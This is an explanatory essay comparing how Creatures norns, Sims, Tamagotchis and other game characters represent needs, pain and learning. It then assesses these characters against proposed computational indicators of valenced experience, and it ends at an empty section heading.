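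Grand has since suggested a more generous comparison, between norns and the creatures of *Phantasia*, a game he is developing. He was replying to *A brief primer on the difference between Albians and Phantasians*, a forum post in which the player foggygoofball compared the two. Grand explained that each part of the newer brains learns the average change in drives that follows from a given state, and uses these averages to predict which state would be most comfortable. He called this "quite like Creatures".

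The comparison is partly right, because a norn's weights also come to reflect how its drives have changed after an action. But each weight combines hunger, pain, boredom and every other drive into one number for one situation and one action. In the newer creatures, a high-level part of the brain can work towards a state it predicts will be better. It sends instructions to lower levels, for example to plan a route to where the creature last saw food. The 1996 paper describes nothing similar in norns.

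Grand and colleagues describe no *separate estimate of value* in the norn's brain, meaning a stored estimate of how good a situation is, apart from what to do in it. Many learning programs have such an estimate and learn from the difference between it and the reward that arrives. If the reward matches the estimate, nothing changes. If the expected reward doesn't arrive, the estimate falls. In Grand and colleagues' description, a norn's connections respond to the reward itself, so a norn can learn as much from its hundredth meal as from its first, and the absence of an expected meal has no effect of its own.

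An estimate of value also helps with long sequences of actions. If a learner has learned to value standing next to a lift because lifts lead to food, reaching the lift can itself act as a reward. A norn gets its reward only with the food, and by then the connections that led it to the lift may no longer be susceptible. *Peeking inside the mind of a norn* reports that norns bred without instincts cope very badly without human help, particularly with lifts. This fits the explanation, but the post does not explain why lifts are so hard, and *Creatures 3* norns have a different brain.

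A *self-model* would represent the norn as a single thing with a body and states of its own. Norns have many signals about themselves, such as their drives, and Zucconi's table of object classes includes one for "current norn". The perception lobe also receives the output of the attention lobe, so concept cells can respond to what the norn is looking at. But nothing in the published design combines these signals into a single representation of the norn. When a norn's pain drive is high, a cell for pain is active, but no part of the network represents the pain as belonging to the norn.

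### Do instincts and dreams change this?

Norns hatch with some instincts, so they do not have to learn everything from experience. According to Zucconi, the first norns had 19 and those of *Creatures 2* had 44. Six of the original 19 cover basic needs, such as eating when hungry, resting when tired and moving about when bored. Two encourage males to court and mate. The other 11 reward a norn for doing what the player tells it to, such as approaching an object when the player types "come".

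These eleven are relevant to Sharples's remark that norns, because they can acquire a language, learn "not just by crude behavioural reinforcement". When a player types a noun, the noun directs a norn's attention without any reward. But in the first game, at least, a norn's tendency to obey verbs comes from reinforcement that its genes supply.

An instinct gene specifies a situation, an action and a chemical, usually reward or punishment. The norn processes its instincts while it sleeps. Players say the program presents the sleeping brain with the situation and the action, then the consequence, which strengthens the connections between them. According to *Peeking inside the mind of a norn*, a sleeping norn goes through a new situation every five seconds, and norns also dream in the egg, so they hatch with some of this learning done.

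*CAOS-Programmierung*, a reference list of script commands for the later games, includes a command that makes a creature fall asleep and dream, and confirms that the creature processes its instincts while dreaming. It also lists a brain command that makes a creature process a chosen number of instincts and another that sets the weight of a connection directly. A player could use the second to give a norn an aversion to something that had never hurt it, either awake or in a dream.

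A norn's dreams have content that comes from its genes, and they leave lasting changes in its network's weights. They do not give the norn a model of outcomes, so when it later faces food, it does not replay the dream to predict what eating would do. The gene for the eating instinct links hunger, food and "push" to a chemical, but does not represent the fact that food relieves hunger.

*Creatures 3* made larger changes to the brain. hello-robotto, a player who studied the official gene editor, counts fifteen lobes, with thirteen decision cells and 440 cells in a "combination lobe" that replaced the concept lobe. The combination lobe receives the drives and sends signals to the attention lobe, so a norn's hunger can now help direct its gaze to food. Dreaming appears to raise susceptibility from about 0.8 to 1, which would let instincts change the brain more easily than waking experience does.

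The new brain also has a response lobe that receives signals from the decision lobe and sends signals to the drives. This link could carry a prediction of how an action will affect the norn's needs, but hello-robotto's guide does not describe the wiring between lobes in enough detail to show whether it does.

Two other lobes come closer to a separate estimate of value. The mood lobe is a single cell that receives the drives and is meant to represent the norn's overall mood. It sends its output to a friend-or-foe lobe of 36 cells, which is meant to store the norn's positive or negative attitude towards each creature it knows. Hello-robotto reports that the friend-or-foe lobe did not work in the game as sold, apparently because of faulty connections. Since the mood lobe sends its output nowhere else, it cannot have influenced a standard norn's decisions either. The Creatures Full of Edits genes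 repair the connections, and norns with them store an estimate of how good or bad particular creatures are, separately from any one action. The friend-or-foe lobe holds no such estimate for food, places or the norn's own condition.

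## How do later virtual pets and needs-based characters represent their needs?

When a norn's hunger is high, it makes some actions more likely than others, and when it falls, the norn's network changes to favour whatever the norn was doing. Many other game characters have a *needs meter*, a stored number for one need that decays over time. In the simplest virtual pets this number has neither effect, while in *The Sims* it influences which actions a character takes but does not cause learning.

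### Meters for the owner to fill

Bandai, a Japanese toy company, began selling the Tamagotchi in November 1996, the same month *Creatures* came out. The Tamagotchi is an egg-shaped toy, and the animal on its small screen has one row of hearts for hunger and another for happiness. The hearts empty over time. When a row is empty, the toy beeps to prompt the owner, who presses buttons to feed the animal or play a game with it. The animal cannot look for food, so an empty row does not affect what it chooses to do. The toy also records neglect, which helps determine which adult the animal grows into.

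Owners can also scold a Tamagotchi, which sometimes beeps when it needs nothing. Scolding it then only adds to a discipline meter, whereas slapping a norn changes how likely it is to repeat a particular action.

In PF.Magic's *Dogz* (1995) and *Catz* (1996), the pets roamed the computer's desktop by themselves. An owner could encourage a behaviour with a treat or discourage it with a squirt from a spray bottle, so the pets learned from reward and punishment without the simulated chemistry that norns have.

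### How a Sim chooses what to do

*The Sims*, which Will Wright designed at Maxis, came out in February 2000. The player runs a household of simulated people, called Sims, who act on their own when they have no orders. Wright took the idea for their behaviour partly from insects. According to PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, he had been making *SimAnt*, whose ants set their priorities by scent markers around them, and in *The Sims* he used household objects in place of the scents. *Smart Objects*, a page of study notes, quotes him as saying that the team made "the people really dumb" and the objects "really smart".

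In *The Sims*, needs are called *motives*. An early Maxis design page, *Jefferson* (1997), lists five physical motives (energy, comfort, hunger, hygiene and bladder) and five mental ones (alertness, stress, environment, social and entertainment). It defines happiness as a product of these motives and measures it over four periods, from the present moment to a lifetime. Bourse's *Artificial Intelligence in The Sims series* lists the released game's eight motives as hunger, comfort, hygiene, bladder, energy, fun, social and room. Room depends on the architecture and furniture around the Sim. Neither list includes pain.

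Forbus and Wright (2001), in *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims*, explain how the motives lead to action. Every object has a list of the activities it makes possible. Each activity has one procedure that checks whether it is available, another that carries it out, and an *advertisement*, a set of numbers for how much the activity should satisfy each motive. A toilet, for example, advertises up to 70 points for bladder. Feeding the fish in an aquarium advertises between 1 and 11 points of fun, depending on how playful the Sim is. An object's designer can also make its advertisement weaken with distance.

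A Sim compares the available activities and picks the one that would make it happiest at that moment. The object's script then moves the Sim through the activity. In Bourse's example, the fridge's script sends the Sim to a counter to prepare food, to the stove to cook it, to a table to eat and then to the dishwasher. Sims are objects too, so when one Sim kisses another, the script comes from the Sim being kissed.

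This arrangement makes the game easy to extend, because each new object comes with its own instructions and nobody has to reprogram the Sims. It also leaves very little logic inside the Sim. Bourse describes this as "No logic in the sim", a slight exaggeration because the Sim's meters and personality affect every choice.

### One choice between a fridge and a television

Before a Sim compares the advertisements, the game multiplies each promised amount by a weight that depends on how low the motive is. The weights matter because, as Bourse notes, slight hunger hardly affects a Sim's mood but great hunger lowers it a lot. The published descriptions give the general rule but not the full set of curves, so this example uses a simple invented weight, with each meter running from 0 (empty) to 100 (full):

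score = advertised amount × (100 − current level) ÷ 100

Suppose a Sim has a hunger meter at 30 and a fun meter at 60. The fridge advertises 50 points for hunger and the television 70 points for fun. The table also shows what happens after the meal, and what would have happened if the fridge were far enough away to lose 30 per cent of its score. It leaves out the fun the Sim loses while eating.

| Situation | Hunger meter | Fun meter | Fridge | Television | Higher score |
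|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before eating | 30 | 60 | 50 × 0.7 = 35 | 70 × 0.4 = 28 | Fridge |
| After eating | 80 | 60 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 70 × 0.4 = 28 | Television |
| Before eating, fridge far away | 30 | 60 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | 70 × 0.4 = 28 | Television |

The television offers more points than the fridge, but the hungry Sim goes to the fridge because its hunger meter is lower. Once it has eaten, it watches television. To an observer, it looks like an animal that seeks food when hungry and loses interest when full. A norn behaves this way after some experience, but the Sim needs none. Whenever the Sim's meters return to 30 and 60, the fridge scores 35 again, even after a thousand meals.

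According to Bourse, a Sim in the first game picks at random from the four highest-scoring activities, so with only two objects in the house even the hungry Sim might watch television. In *The Sims 3* (2009), the probability of choosing an activity is proportional to the happiness it would bring. With the invented figures, the hungry Sim would choose the fridge about 56 per cent of the time (35 in 63).

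The randomness makes the game more entertaining. Wright told PC Gamer that the Sims' early autonomy was too good, and that almost anything the player did was worse than leaving them alone. Bourse similarly says that Sims should survive without orders, but not so well that the player has no reason to play.

Sims in later games of the series still choose one action at a time. David Graham, the lead AI programmer for the original release of *The Sims 4* (2014), said in PC Gamer's *Sims don't plan anything, says former Sims 4 developer* that the program repeatedly works out what a Sim wants next from its motives and traits. A player can queue a sensible series of tasks for a Sim, but a Sim left alone cannot decide to go to bed early to prepare for the next morning.

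### Craving without experience

Forbus and Wright show how to build the Joy Booth, an object that makes the Sims' lack of learning easy to see. They started from the shower, removed the undressing and the need for privacy, and gave the booth strong advertisements for social, fun and mood. When a Sim comes out, the booth raises those three values and lowers hygiene a little. The Sims and their neighbours used it so much that they neglected their friendships and lost sleep. With early versions, they kept using it until they collapsed.

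Forbus and Wright call the result "a kind of SimHeroin". A person has to take heroin before becoming addicted to it, but a Sim is drawn to the booth as strongly before its first visit as after its fiftieth, because the attraction comes entirely from the advertisement. Forbus and Wright suggest, as an exercise for the reader, changing the booth so that an addiction builds up with use.

An object's advertisement and its benefit are also stored separately. The advertisement is in a table of the object's activities, while a line in the procedure raises the Sim's meter. If a programmer deleted that line but kept the advertisement, the booth would do nothing for the Sims, but they would keep going back because their low meters would still give it a high score. A norn would get no reward from such a booth, and its connections would gradually lose any strength they had gained from earlier rewards.

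A Sim keeps some record of its past in its skills, such as logic, and in a relationship score for every other Sim, which affects how the two can interact. But Bourse describes no mechanism for learning from good or bad results, and suggests reinforcement learning for babies as a possible future improvement.

Players see more in these characters than the program contains. *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk* recounts that the developers wrote a complicated model of which urinal a Sim would use. If someone stood at the leftmost of three, a Sim was supposed to take the rightmost, unless it had an odd personality. The model did not work reliably, so the team replaced it with a random number. Players were just as happy to make up stories that explained the choices by the Sims' personalities.

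The same system can also run things that nobody thinks have feelings. According to Bourse, the developers of a later version of the series treated the whole town as an object with "underlying desires", such as a certain employment rate or balance of the sexes. The program satisfies these by causing births and deaths and by giving people jobs. It handles a town with too few workers much as it handles a hungry Sim, by picking an action to raise a number that is too low.

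### Learning from a slap in *Black & White*

In *Black & White* (Lionhead, 2001), the player is a god with a giant animal companion. The player cannot control this creature directly, but can stroke or slap it after it does something. According to The Decoder's *Beyond the virtual dollhouse*, the strokes and slaps trained a learning program that shaped the creature's "desires, beliefs, and intentions". Game Developer's *Postmortem*, the studio's own account, describes the creature as a gamble and says that Richard Evans, the AI programmer, first had to consider what learning was and how practice works.

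In Evans's design, a desire such as hunger is a number that the program calculates from several inputs, such as how little energy the creature has and whether food is in view. Each input has a weight that training can change. A separate structure, called a decision tree, sorts objects by their features and predicts what feedback each kind will bring. If the player slaps the creature whenever it eats a villager and strokes it whenever it eats a sheep, the tree can divide food into people and other things. The creature still gets just as hungry as before, but it chooses different food.

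A norn learns from a slap partly through its pain chemistry. The Decoder describes the slap in *Black & White* more simply, as an input to the learning program, so the creature can learn from it without any variable that represents being hurt. In *The Sims*, by contrast, bodily needs direct behaviour, but the Sim learns nothing from them. Evidence that a character has needs is therefore not evidence that it learns from meeting them.

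### Pain and mood in *RimWorld*

A needs meter can also turn a behaviour on and off. A design article in Game Developer describes a gorilla that starts looking for food when its food level drops below one threshold and stops when the level passes a second, higher one. If it eats everything available and its level is still between the two, it waits forever for more food. The meter tracks the gorilla's food level but not whether waiting has helped, so the article recommends limiting how long the gorilla keeps trying.

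*RimWorld* (Ludeon Studios, full release 2018), a game about running a colony on a distant planet, uses thresholds of this kind. A colonist who gets hungry enough will normally stop work to eat. Unlike *The Sims*, the game also has an explicit value for pain, which it calculates as a percentage from the colonist's injuries and illnesses.

Pain in the game reduces a colonist's consciousness, which makes the colonist worse at almost everything, and a colonist in enough pain collapses. Pain also lowers mood. Mood depends on a list of current "thoughts", each worth a certain number of points, so a good meal might offset part of the effect of a wound. When mood falls below a threshold, the colonist may have a breakdown and wander off, binge on food or start a fight.

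The designers separated pain from its unpleasantness. Colonists with the "masochist" trait gain mood from pain instead of losing it, though a wound gives them the same pain percentage as anyone else and reduces their consciousness just as much. In the terms used for norns, the pain percentage corresponds to nociception, the signalling of damage, and the mood points come closer to functional valence. But the points have only a few of the effects that unpleasantness has in people. A burn makes a breakdown more likely, but it doesn't teach the colonist to be careful near fire.

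### Two-ended drives in Phantasia

The animals of *Phantasia*, Grand's game in development, also have simulated chemistry, but they live in a three-dimensional world. Most of the published detail comes from forum posts by a player, foggygoofball, who had read the code for about a week and estimated that the account was "40-80 percent accurate". Grand replied that the player's assumptions were mostly right and added some explanations. The posts describe unfinished work. Toxins and medicines, for example, could wait until the creatures were complete.

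The chemistry of Phantasians is close to that of *Creatures*. *Chemistry in Phantasians*, by foggygoofball, lists about sixty chemicals, with notes by Grand. Most drives have a pair of chemicals that raise or lower them, much like the drive raisers and reducers in norns. The main difference is that one chemical often covers two opposite needs. For example, norns have separate chemicals for loneliness and crowdedness, while Phantasians have a single chemical that leads them to look for company at one end of its scale and prefer to be alone at the other.

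Grand explained how the brain reads such a chemical. When the concentration of the hunger chemical is 0, the creature is much too full and its discomfort is −1. At 0.5 it is comfortable and its discomfort is 0. At 1 it is very hungry and its discomfort is +1. On a straight line through these points:

discomfort = 2 × concentration − 1

The sign shows whether the creature is above or below its comfort point, and only the size of the number shows how bad the departure is. Grand kept the sign because a change in concentration from 0.4 to 0.6 would otherwise look like no change. Both concentrations are 0.2 away from comfort on the new scale, but the creature is slightly too full at 0.4 and slightly hungry at 0.6.

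This is closer than the norn's chemistry to Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which too much is as bad as too little. In Grand's note on thirst, rain raises a creature's water level as if it were drinking. A dry creature can therefore learn to stay out in the rain, but it comes to want shelter as it gets wetter. Sickness is an exception because, when it acts as a drive, only one extreme is bad, so any improvement is good.

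*Chemistry in Phantasians* describes a single chemical for pain and pleasure, hedoate, as the "pain vs pleasure drive", with one partner that increases pleasure and another that decreases it. If hedoate works as described, a creature hurt while enjoying itself would register only the balance of the two, because one concentration cannot be high and low at once. People can feel both together, as when they enjoy a painfully hot curry.

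Fear and anger also share a chemical, but Grand wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with this choice because anger does not seem to be the opposite of fear. He mentioned academic schemes that place emotions on two axes, one from positive to negative and the other from active to passive. He could not find a good way to represent such a scheme in the chemistry because a chemical has only one dimension.

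The list also has a chemical for frustration, which rises when the creature tries to do something with its mouth and fails, or when the object does not respond. Grand writes that this teaches the creature not to try the same action on the same object again. Norns lack such a signal, and one could have helped the gorilla waiting for food that never comes.

### Telling a language model that it is hungry

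*Precursors*, a free browser game by Multiverse Studios, combines chemistry modelled on *Creatures* with a *large language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Its creatures include the developer's own version of norns. Multiverse Studios' *Biochemistry* lists 48 chemicals, each with a concentration between 0 and 1. Fourteen are drives, including pain, hunger, fear, happiness and sadness. Injury has its own chemical, separate from pain, and a simulated endorphin can temporarily mask injury signals.

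The game turns the level of each drive into words and gives them to the language model that writes the creature's speech. A level above 0.10 becomes "slightly", above 0.30 "somewhat", above 0.65 "very" and above 0.85 "desperately". Hunger levels of 0.66 and 0.84 therefore both produce "you are very hungry". Multiverse Studios' *The 48 Chemicals That Make a Norn Feel* describes a slightly different summary that also includes the numbers.

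The developer chose this design because they consider language models good at interpreting a state but poor at keeping one consistent. Without the simulated chemistry, a model might have a character complain of hunger in one line and show no sign of it in the next. With the chemistry, the hunger stays until the creature eats. The design makes engineering sense, and it also makes the creature's speech better evidence of its stored state than the speech of an ordinary chatbot playing a character.

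Multiverse Studios goes further and claims that a norn with falling glucose and a high hunger drive "is hungry, in the only sense that matters for simulation". It also writes that the in-game makers of these creatures "did not simulate emotion. They implemented it." If we read "that matters for simulation" strictly, the first claim means only that the simulation contains a hunger variable with the right causes and effects. The second claim is much stronger, and the developer supports it mainly by describing the chemistry. Its report that the creatures "feel inhabited" in testing describes people's impressions, and people also saw personality in a random number.

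According to the wiki page, a norn "cannot lie about being hungry". This is true of the stored chemical, but a language model writes the speech, which can omit or contradict what the model's instructions contain. The only connection between the chemistry and the words is also the one that the developer wrote. If a programmer attached the word "afraid" to the hunger chemical, the creature would talk fluently about its fear while its body ran short of food. In both cases the eloquence comes from the model's training on human writing, so we learn little about the hunger from a moving description of it, beyond the adverb in the model's instructions.

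The language model does not set the creature's chemicals directly, but it has more influence than the slogan "it does not decide" suggests. The developer says the model uses the summary to shape the creature's decisions as well as its speech. If those decisions determine whether the creature eats, the model indirectly affects how hungry the creature becomes. The chemistry includes dopamine, which the wiki calls a reward signal and the core of habit formation, but the developer's pages do not explain how a rise in dopamine would change what the creature does next time.

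### The designs compared

The table compares these designs with the norn of the first *Creatures*. "Body model" means anything the program simulates about the character's body besides its needs.

| Character | Stored need | Effect on choice | Learning from reward or punishment | Body model | Separate pain signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norn | Thirteen drive chemicals | Makes some actions more likely | Yes, through chemicals that change connections | Chemistry, including hormones and illness | Yes, a pain drive |
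| Tamagotchi | Hearts for hunger and happiness | Almost none; prompts the owner | No; scolding fills a discipline meter | Age, weight and sickness | No |
| *Dogz* and *Catz* pets | Simple needs | Some, but details uncertain | Yes, from treats and the spray bottle | No simulated chemistry | Uncertain |
| Sim | Eight motives | Raises the scores of activities that promise relief | No | Very little | None in the published lists |
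| *Black & White* creature | Desires such as hunger | Sets what the creature tries to do | Yes, from strokes and slaps | Energy and body condition | None described |
| *RimWorld* colonist | Food, rest, recreation and others | Interrupts work; low mood can cause a breakdown | Not from pain | Body parts, injuries and diseases | Yes, a percentage |
| *Phantasia* creature | Mostly two-ended drive chemicals | Favours states that promise more comfort | Yes, from average changes in drives | Chemistry and about 40 to 50 body parts | Shares a chemical with pleasure |
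| *Precursors* norn | Fourteen drive chemicals | Reaches the language model as words | Claimed, but mechanism not explained | Chemistry and organs | Yes, separate from injury |

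## Which computational indicators of valence do these creatures meet?

A norn has a pain drive and a chemical that makes it learn to avoid things. A Sim has neither, and a Tamagotchi has little more than rows of hearts. Whether these differences matter depends on what valence requires. In *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, Campero (2024) collected 13 proposed indicators from work on animal sentience, anaesthesia, medical disorders, evolution, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Most describe a mechanism that one could at least roughly look for in a program.

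The collection relies on *computational functionalism*, the view that a physical system is conscious because of how it processes information, regardless of what it is made of. Campero considers this plausible enough to be worth pursuing, but notes that some theorists think timing, biological complexity or the difference between analogue and digital signals also matters. If they are right, a program could have all 13 mechanisms without feeling anything.

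No published study appears to score game characters against these proposals. The scores below come from comparing the proposals with the games' published designs, and some depend on how strictly one reads a proposal.

### What a valenced state does

Campero finds four components of valence in much of the literature. The first is its *motivational role*, which is to move a creature to act. The second is *commensurability*, which lets the creature weigh unlike things against each other, such as hunger and a sore foot. The third is *self-reflexivity*, since a person in pain wants both the damage and the pain itself to end. The fourth is *mineness*, the sense that an experience belongs to the one who has it.

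Williams uses a similar list to assess language models, but begins with some weaker conditions. The system must have an internal state that comes and goes, varies in strength and has some feature that distinguishes good from bad. The state must also respond to events in a fairly regular way, without anyone asking about it. A norn's reward and punishment chemicals meet all of these conditions. They rise and decay, their amounts vary, and they have opposite effects on learning. The same meal can produce more of one or the other, depending predictably on the norn's hunger and genes.

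Creatures in other games meet fewer of these indicators. A Sim's hunger meter varies in strength, but the published descriptions don't include a point where bad turns into good. In *Phantasia*, both ends of a creature's discomfort scale are bad, so its plus and minus signs don't distinguish good from bad either.

Williams warns that meeting these conditions shows very little. A preference or a belief about what is valuable could also meet them without feeling like anything. The more demanding conditions concern what the state does.

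**Motivation.** Good feelings lead a creature to seek more of something and bad ones to seek less, and stronger feelings usually have stronger effects. In a norn, more reward or punishment produces a larger change in the connections in its brain. A low meter similarly influences a Sim's next choice but leaves no lasting change.

**Ending the feeling itself.** People sometimes act to relieve a feeling without treating its cause, as when they take painkillers for a headache. In *Valence*, Barlassina (2021) builds a theory on this kind of motivation, in which a pleasant state issues the command "More of me!" and an unpleasant state issues "Less of me!"

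A norn can learn to seek pain relief. A pat from the player's hand releases some pain reducer, for example, so a norn in pain gets extra reward for whatever it did to earn the pat. But the reward comes from the reaction between the reducer and the pain chemical, so it matters how the pain goes away. Williams proposes testing language models with buttons that directly raise or lower the internal state in question. If a player built a similar machine for norns that deleted the pain chemical from the bloodstream, the norn's pain would vanish, but no reducer would react with it and no reward would follow. The norn would never learn to go back to the machine, however much it had been hurting. This counts against self-reflexivity, because the end of its pain has no value for the norn apart from one chemical route to relief.

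**A common currency.** This is Williams's term for what Campero calls commensurability. A creature might use such a currency when it learns, to record how good or bad an outcome was, or when it decides, to compare its options. Norns have the learning version, because relief from hunger, pain or loneliness all produces the same reward chemical. Sims have the deciding version, since the game scores a meal and an evening of television on the same scale. (A norn's decision cells also compare actions on a single scale, but only for the object that the norn is looking at.)

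Williams treats a common currency as a weak sign of valence, because a calm chess player can keep track of who is winning without feeling much about it. Comparing scores in *The Sims* likewise doesn't require either prospect to feel good.

**Mineness.** Williams describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which a language model used the same internal representations for its own character's emotions as for those of the user and of people in stories. Norns do not have this problem, because the published design gives a norn no way to represent another creature's pain. A norn's pain drive is its own in the sense that the chemical is in its own bloodstream, but a car's fuel gauge also measures only that car's tank. Mineness also requires the state to be part of the creature's model of itself, and norns have no such model. Williams's worry about role-play applies to *Precursors*, because a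 language model writes the lines of a creature whose pain it has read about in its instructions.

**Effects on thinking.** In people and other animals, bad moods and emotions draw attention to threats, bring back bad memories and make losses matter more. They also affect how an animal interprets ambiguous cues. Researchers can train an animal to approach one cue for food and avoid another, then show it a cue halfway between them. Animals in a bad state more often avoid it.

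A norn in the first game would show almost none of these effects. Its drives do not influence what it looks at, so pain cannot draw its attention to anything. The norn receives the exact class of the object in front of it, so it has nothing ambiguous to interpret. It does not react to the loss of an expected reward. *RimWorld* comes closer to one of the human effects, because a colonist in pain gets worse at nearly every task, much as people in intense pain get worse at telling high tones from low ones.

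Norns therefore have the basic structure of functional valence and part of its motivational role, but lack most of the other indicators. Sims have a common scale for comparing options, but meet few of the other indicators.

### Ten indicators applied to three designs

The table covers ten of Campero's 13 indicators. The other three need longer treatment: the idea that pleasure connects bodily needs to goal-directed action, predictive processing, and a set of criteria for pain in animals. "Minimal" means the design has the mechanism in about the simplest form that fits the description, and "part" means it has some of the mechanism's pieces.

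| Indicator | Norn | Sim | Tamagotchi |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anticipatory choice*: compares predicted futures by how desirable they are | No; connections sum up the past | Part; objects supply the predictions | No; it chooses almost nothing |
| *Seymour's internal reinforcement signal*: turns damage signals into a separate signal for learning | Part; it has the signal but no higher level of learning | No; it does not learn from its needs | No; scolding only fills a meter |
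| *Actor-critic*: "liking" estimates value, "wanting" controls pursuit | No; it has an actor but no working critic | No; neither part learns | No; it has neither part |
| *Nested forward models*: predicts its own responses, and the errors in those predictions | No; it makes no such predictions | No; it makes no such predictions | No; it makes no such predictions |
| *Conscious Turing Machine*: an intense pain message wins a competition and reaches every part of the system | No; objects compete for attention, but pain does not | No; activities compete, but nothing is broadcast | No; it has no competition |
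| *Costly bidding*: plans pay to compete for control, and the payment is pain | No; actions compete for free | No; objects advertise for free | No; it has no competing plans |
| *Hierarchical self*: assigns feelings to a model of itself | No; it has no self-model | No; it has only an overall happiness score | No; it has no self-model |
| *Imperativism*: signals say more about what to do than about the world | Part; reward and punishment fit, pain does not | Unclear; it depends on what counts as the world | No; its hearts mostly prompt the owner |
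| *Threshold*: damage signals become pain above a certain level | Minimal; receptors and cells have thresholds | No; it has no damage signal | No; it has no damage signal |
| *Appraisal*: evaluates events by what they mean for the creature | Minimal; the same food can reward or punish | Minimal; the same object scores higher when a need is greater | No; it only counts what it has received |

The Sim comes closer than the norn to meeting the indicator of anticipatory choice. Farnsworth and Elwood, who proposed this indicator in 2023, described an animal that predicts the results of its possible actions and rates them on a single scale of desirability. In their account, pain is the state of the animal's self-model that represents the gap between its present condition and its goal. A Sim rates its options by their expected benefit and picks a high-scoring one, but the designers set those expectations,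 and the Sim cannot correct them when they are wrong. A norn has the gap, because its drives measure how far it is from comfort, but it makes no predictions.

Of the more demanding proposals, Seymour's fits norns best. In this model, the brain uses damage signals from the body to generate a separate signal that teaches the animal what to avoid. The norn's pain raiser splits into pain and punishment in much the same way. But Seymour's full model has several levels of control, from fast reflexes up to slow planning, and Seymour associates conscious pain with the top level, whereas all of a norn's learned choices go through one network. Expectation is also central to the model, but a norn gets the same 25 units of punishment from hitting a wall however many times it has hit that wall before.

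In an actor-critic design, the critic estimates how good things are and the actor adjusts behaviour to match. Holton and Berridge identified the critic with liking and the actor with wanting. The two can separate in addiction, when people strongly want a drug they no longer much enjoy. Sims would keep returning to a Joy Booth that no longer did anything for them, but they have no critic that learns how good the booth is, so this only resembles wanting without liking. A norn's decision cells work like an actor, but the nearest thing to a critic is the faulty friend-or-foe lobe of *Creatures 3*.

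Key and Brown's standard is stricter. It requires one internal model that predicts how the system will respond to a stimulus and another that predicts the first model's errors. By this standard, even insects probably feel nothing. Key and Brown admit that their account does not explain why awareness should feel like anything.

The *Conscious Turing Machine*, designed by the computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum, has many processors that compete to place a message in a small short-term memory, which broadcasts the winning message to all the processors. The machine is in pain when the winning message is about pain and is so intense that other messages can hardly displace it. The norn's attention lobe also has a competition whose winner affects everything the norn does next, but in the first game only objects in the world can enter it. *Creatures 3* connected the drives to the attention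 lobe, so a need can influence which object wins, but pain itself still cannot win.

Costly bidding treats pain as a penalty that keeps processes in the brain from exaggerating when they compete for control of the body. Discover's *Why Does Pain Hurt?* gives the example of a bee sting, after which separate processes each propose an action, such as swatting the bee away. The penalty makes their bids reliable, just as a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a weak bird could not sustain one. Objects in *The Sims* face no such penalty, so their advertisements can be exaggerated. The Joy Booth could win nearly every competition for a Sim's time because its designers could make it advertise as much as they liked.

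Theories of the hierarchical self draw on *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition in which patients can tell that something is damaging their body but are not distressed by it. On one explanation, the patient's brain registers the damage but does not assign the pain to the part of the self-model that deals with feelings. If this is right, a norn is in some ways like an extreme case of asymbolia, because it registers pain but has no self-model to assign it to. The comparison fails, however, because a norn still learns to avoid what hurt it.

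The norn easily meets the last two indicators, a threshold and appraisal, mainly because they require so little. A threshold would help to explain why wounded soldiers can go for hours or days without reporting pain. Likewise, a small amount of pain chemical in a norn may not pass a receptor's threshold, and so may not change its behaviour. Appraisal theories vary more in what they require. Some require only that the creature evaluate events by their significance for its body, which the norn's drive reactions do. Others also require judgements about who caused an event and whether the creature can control it. Ron Norns show a hint of the judgement about control, since their fear turns to anger much faster when they hit a wall and so may be unable to escape.

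Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because the theories make different kinds of claim. Campero lists Key and Brown's nested forward models as a necessary condition, so if Key and Brown are right, norns feel no pain, whatever else they have. The Blums think their design is sufficient for consciousness, so a creature that lacks it might still be conscious. Campero describes actor-critic learning and costly bidding as ways valence could work, so their absence is weaker evidence against it. Some of the norn's failures also share a cause. The lack of any model that predicts what will happen next accounts for two of them, and the lack of a self-model accounts for another and contributes to the first of those two.

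### When does a pain signal work as a command?

According to imperativism, a pain is more like an instruction, such as "take an umbrella", than a description of the world, such as a weather report. This view can be tested with numbers. In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) classify an internal signal as imperative if it carries more information about behaviour than about the world, and as *indicative*, or descriptive, if it carries more about the world. They offer this as a fallible guide, not a definition.

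Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit.

Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, applied this idea to a simple game between two parts of one body. Campero's report gives the details. A nerve ending in a fingernail senses severe, mild or no pressure, and the nail may be normal or inflamed. The nerve sends one of four messages to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, which then protects the nail with very high, high, low or no priority. Both get 1 point for the best response and lose a point for each step away from it. An inflamed nail needs one step more protection than a normal one under the same pressure. The game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which the nerve sends these messages and the cortex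 always does what they call for:

| Pressure on the nail | Message if normal | Message if inflamed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | Very high |
| Mild | Low | High |
| None | No protection | Low |

Suppose all six combinations are equally likely. "Very high" and "no protection" then each occur one time in six, and "high" and "low" each occur two times in six. Since the message settles the action completely, the information it carries about the action equals the uncertainty about which action will occur:

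2 × (1/6 × log₂ 6) + 2 × (1/3 × log₂ 3) = 0.86 + 1.06 = 1.92 bits

For the world, we start with three equally likely pressures, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. "Very high" can only mean severe pressure, and "no protection" can only mean none. But "high" could mean severe pressure on a normal nail or mild pressure on an inflamed one, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. "Low" is ambiguous in the same way. One of these two messages occurs two-thirds of the time, so on average 0.67 bits remain:

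1.58 − 0.67 = 0.92 bits, allowing for rounding

The message therefore carries about twice as much information about the action as about the pressure, which makes it imperative by this test.

The result depends on treating inflammation as separate from the world. If we count it as part of the world, there are six possible states, and each determines which message the nerve sends, so the message also carries 1.92 bits about the world. Martínez and Barlassina call a state with equal amounts of both kinds of information a "pushmi-pullyu" state, and hold that it has both kinds of content. By "the world" they mean what lies outside the mind and affects the senses, which arguably includes an inflamed fingernail. In general, if what we count as the world completely determines a signal, the signal cannot carry more information about behaviour than about the world.

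### What a norn's signals carry information about

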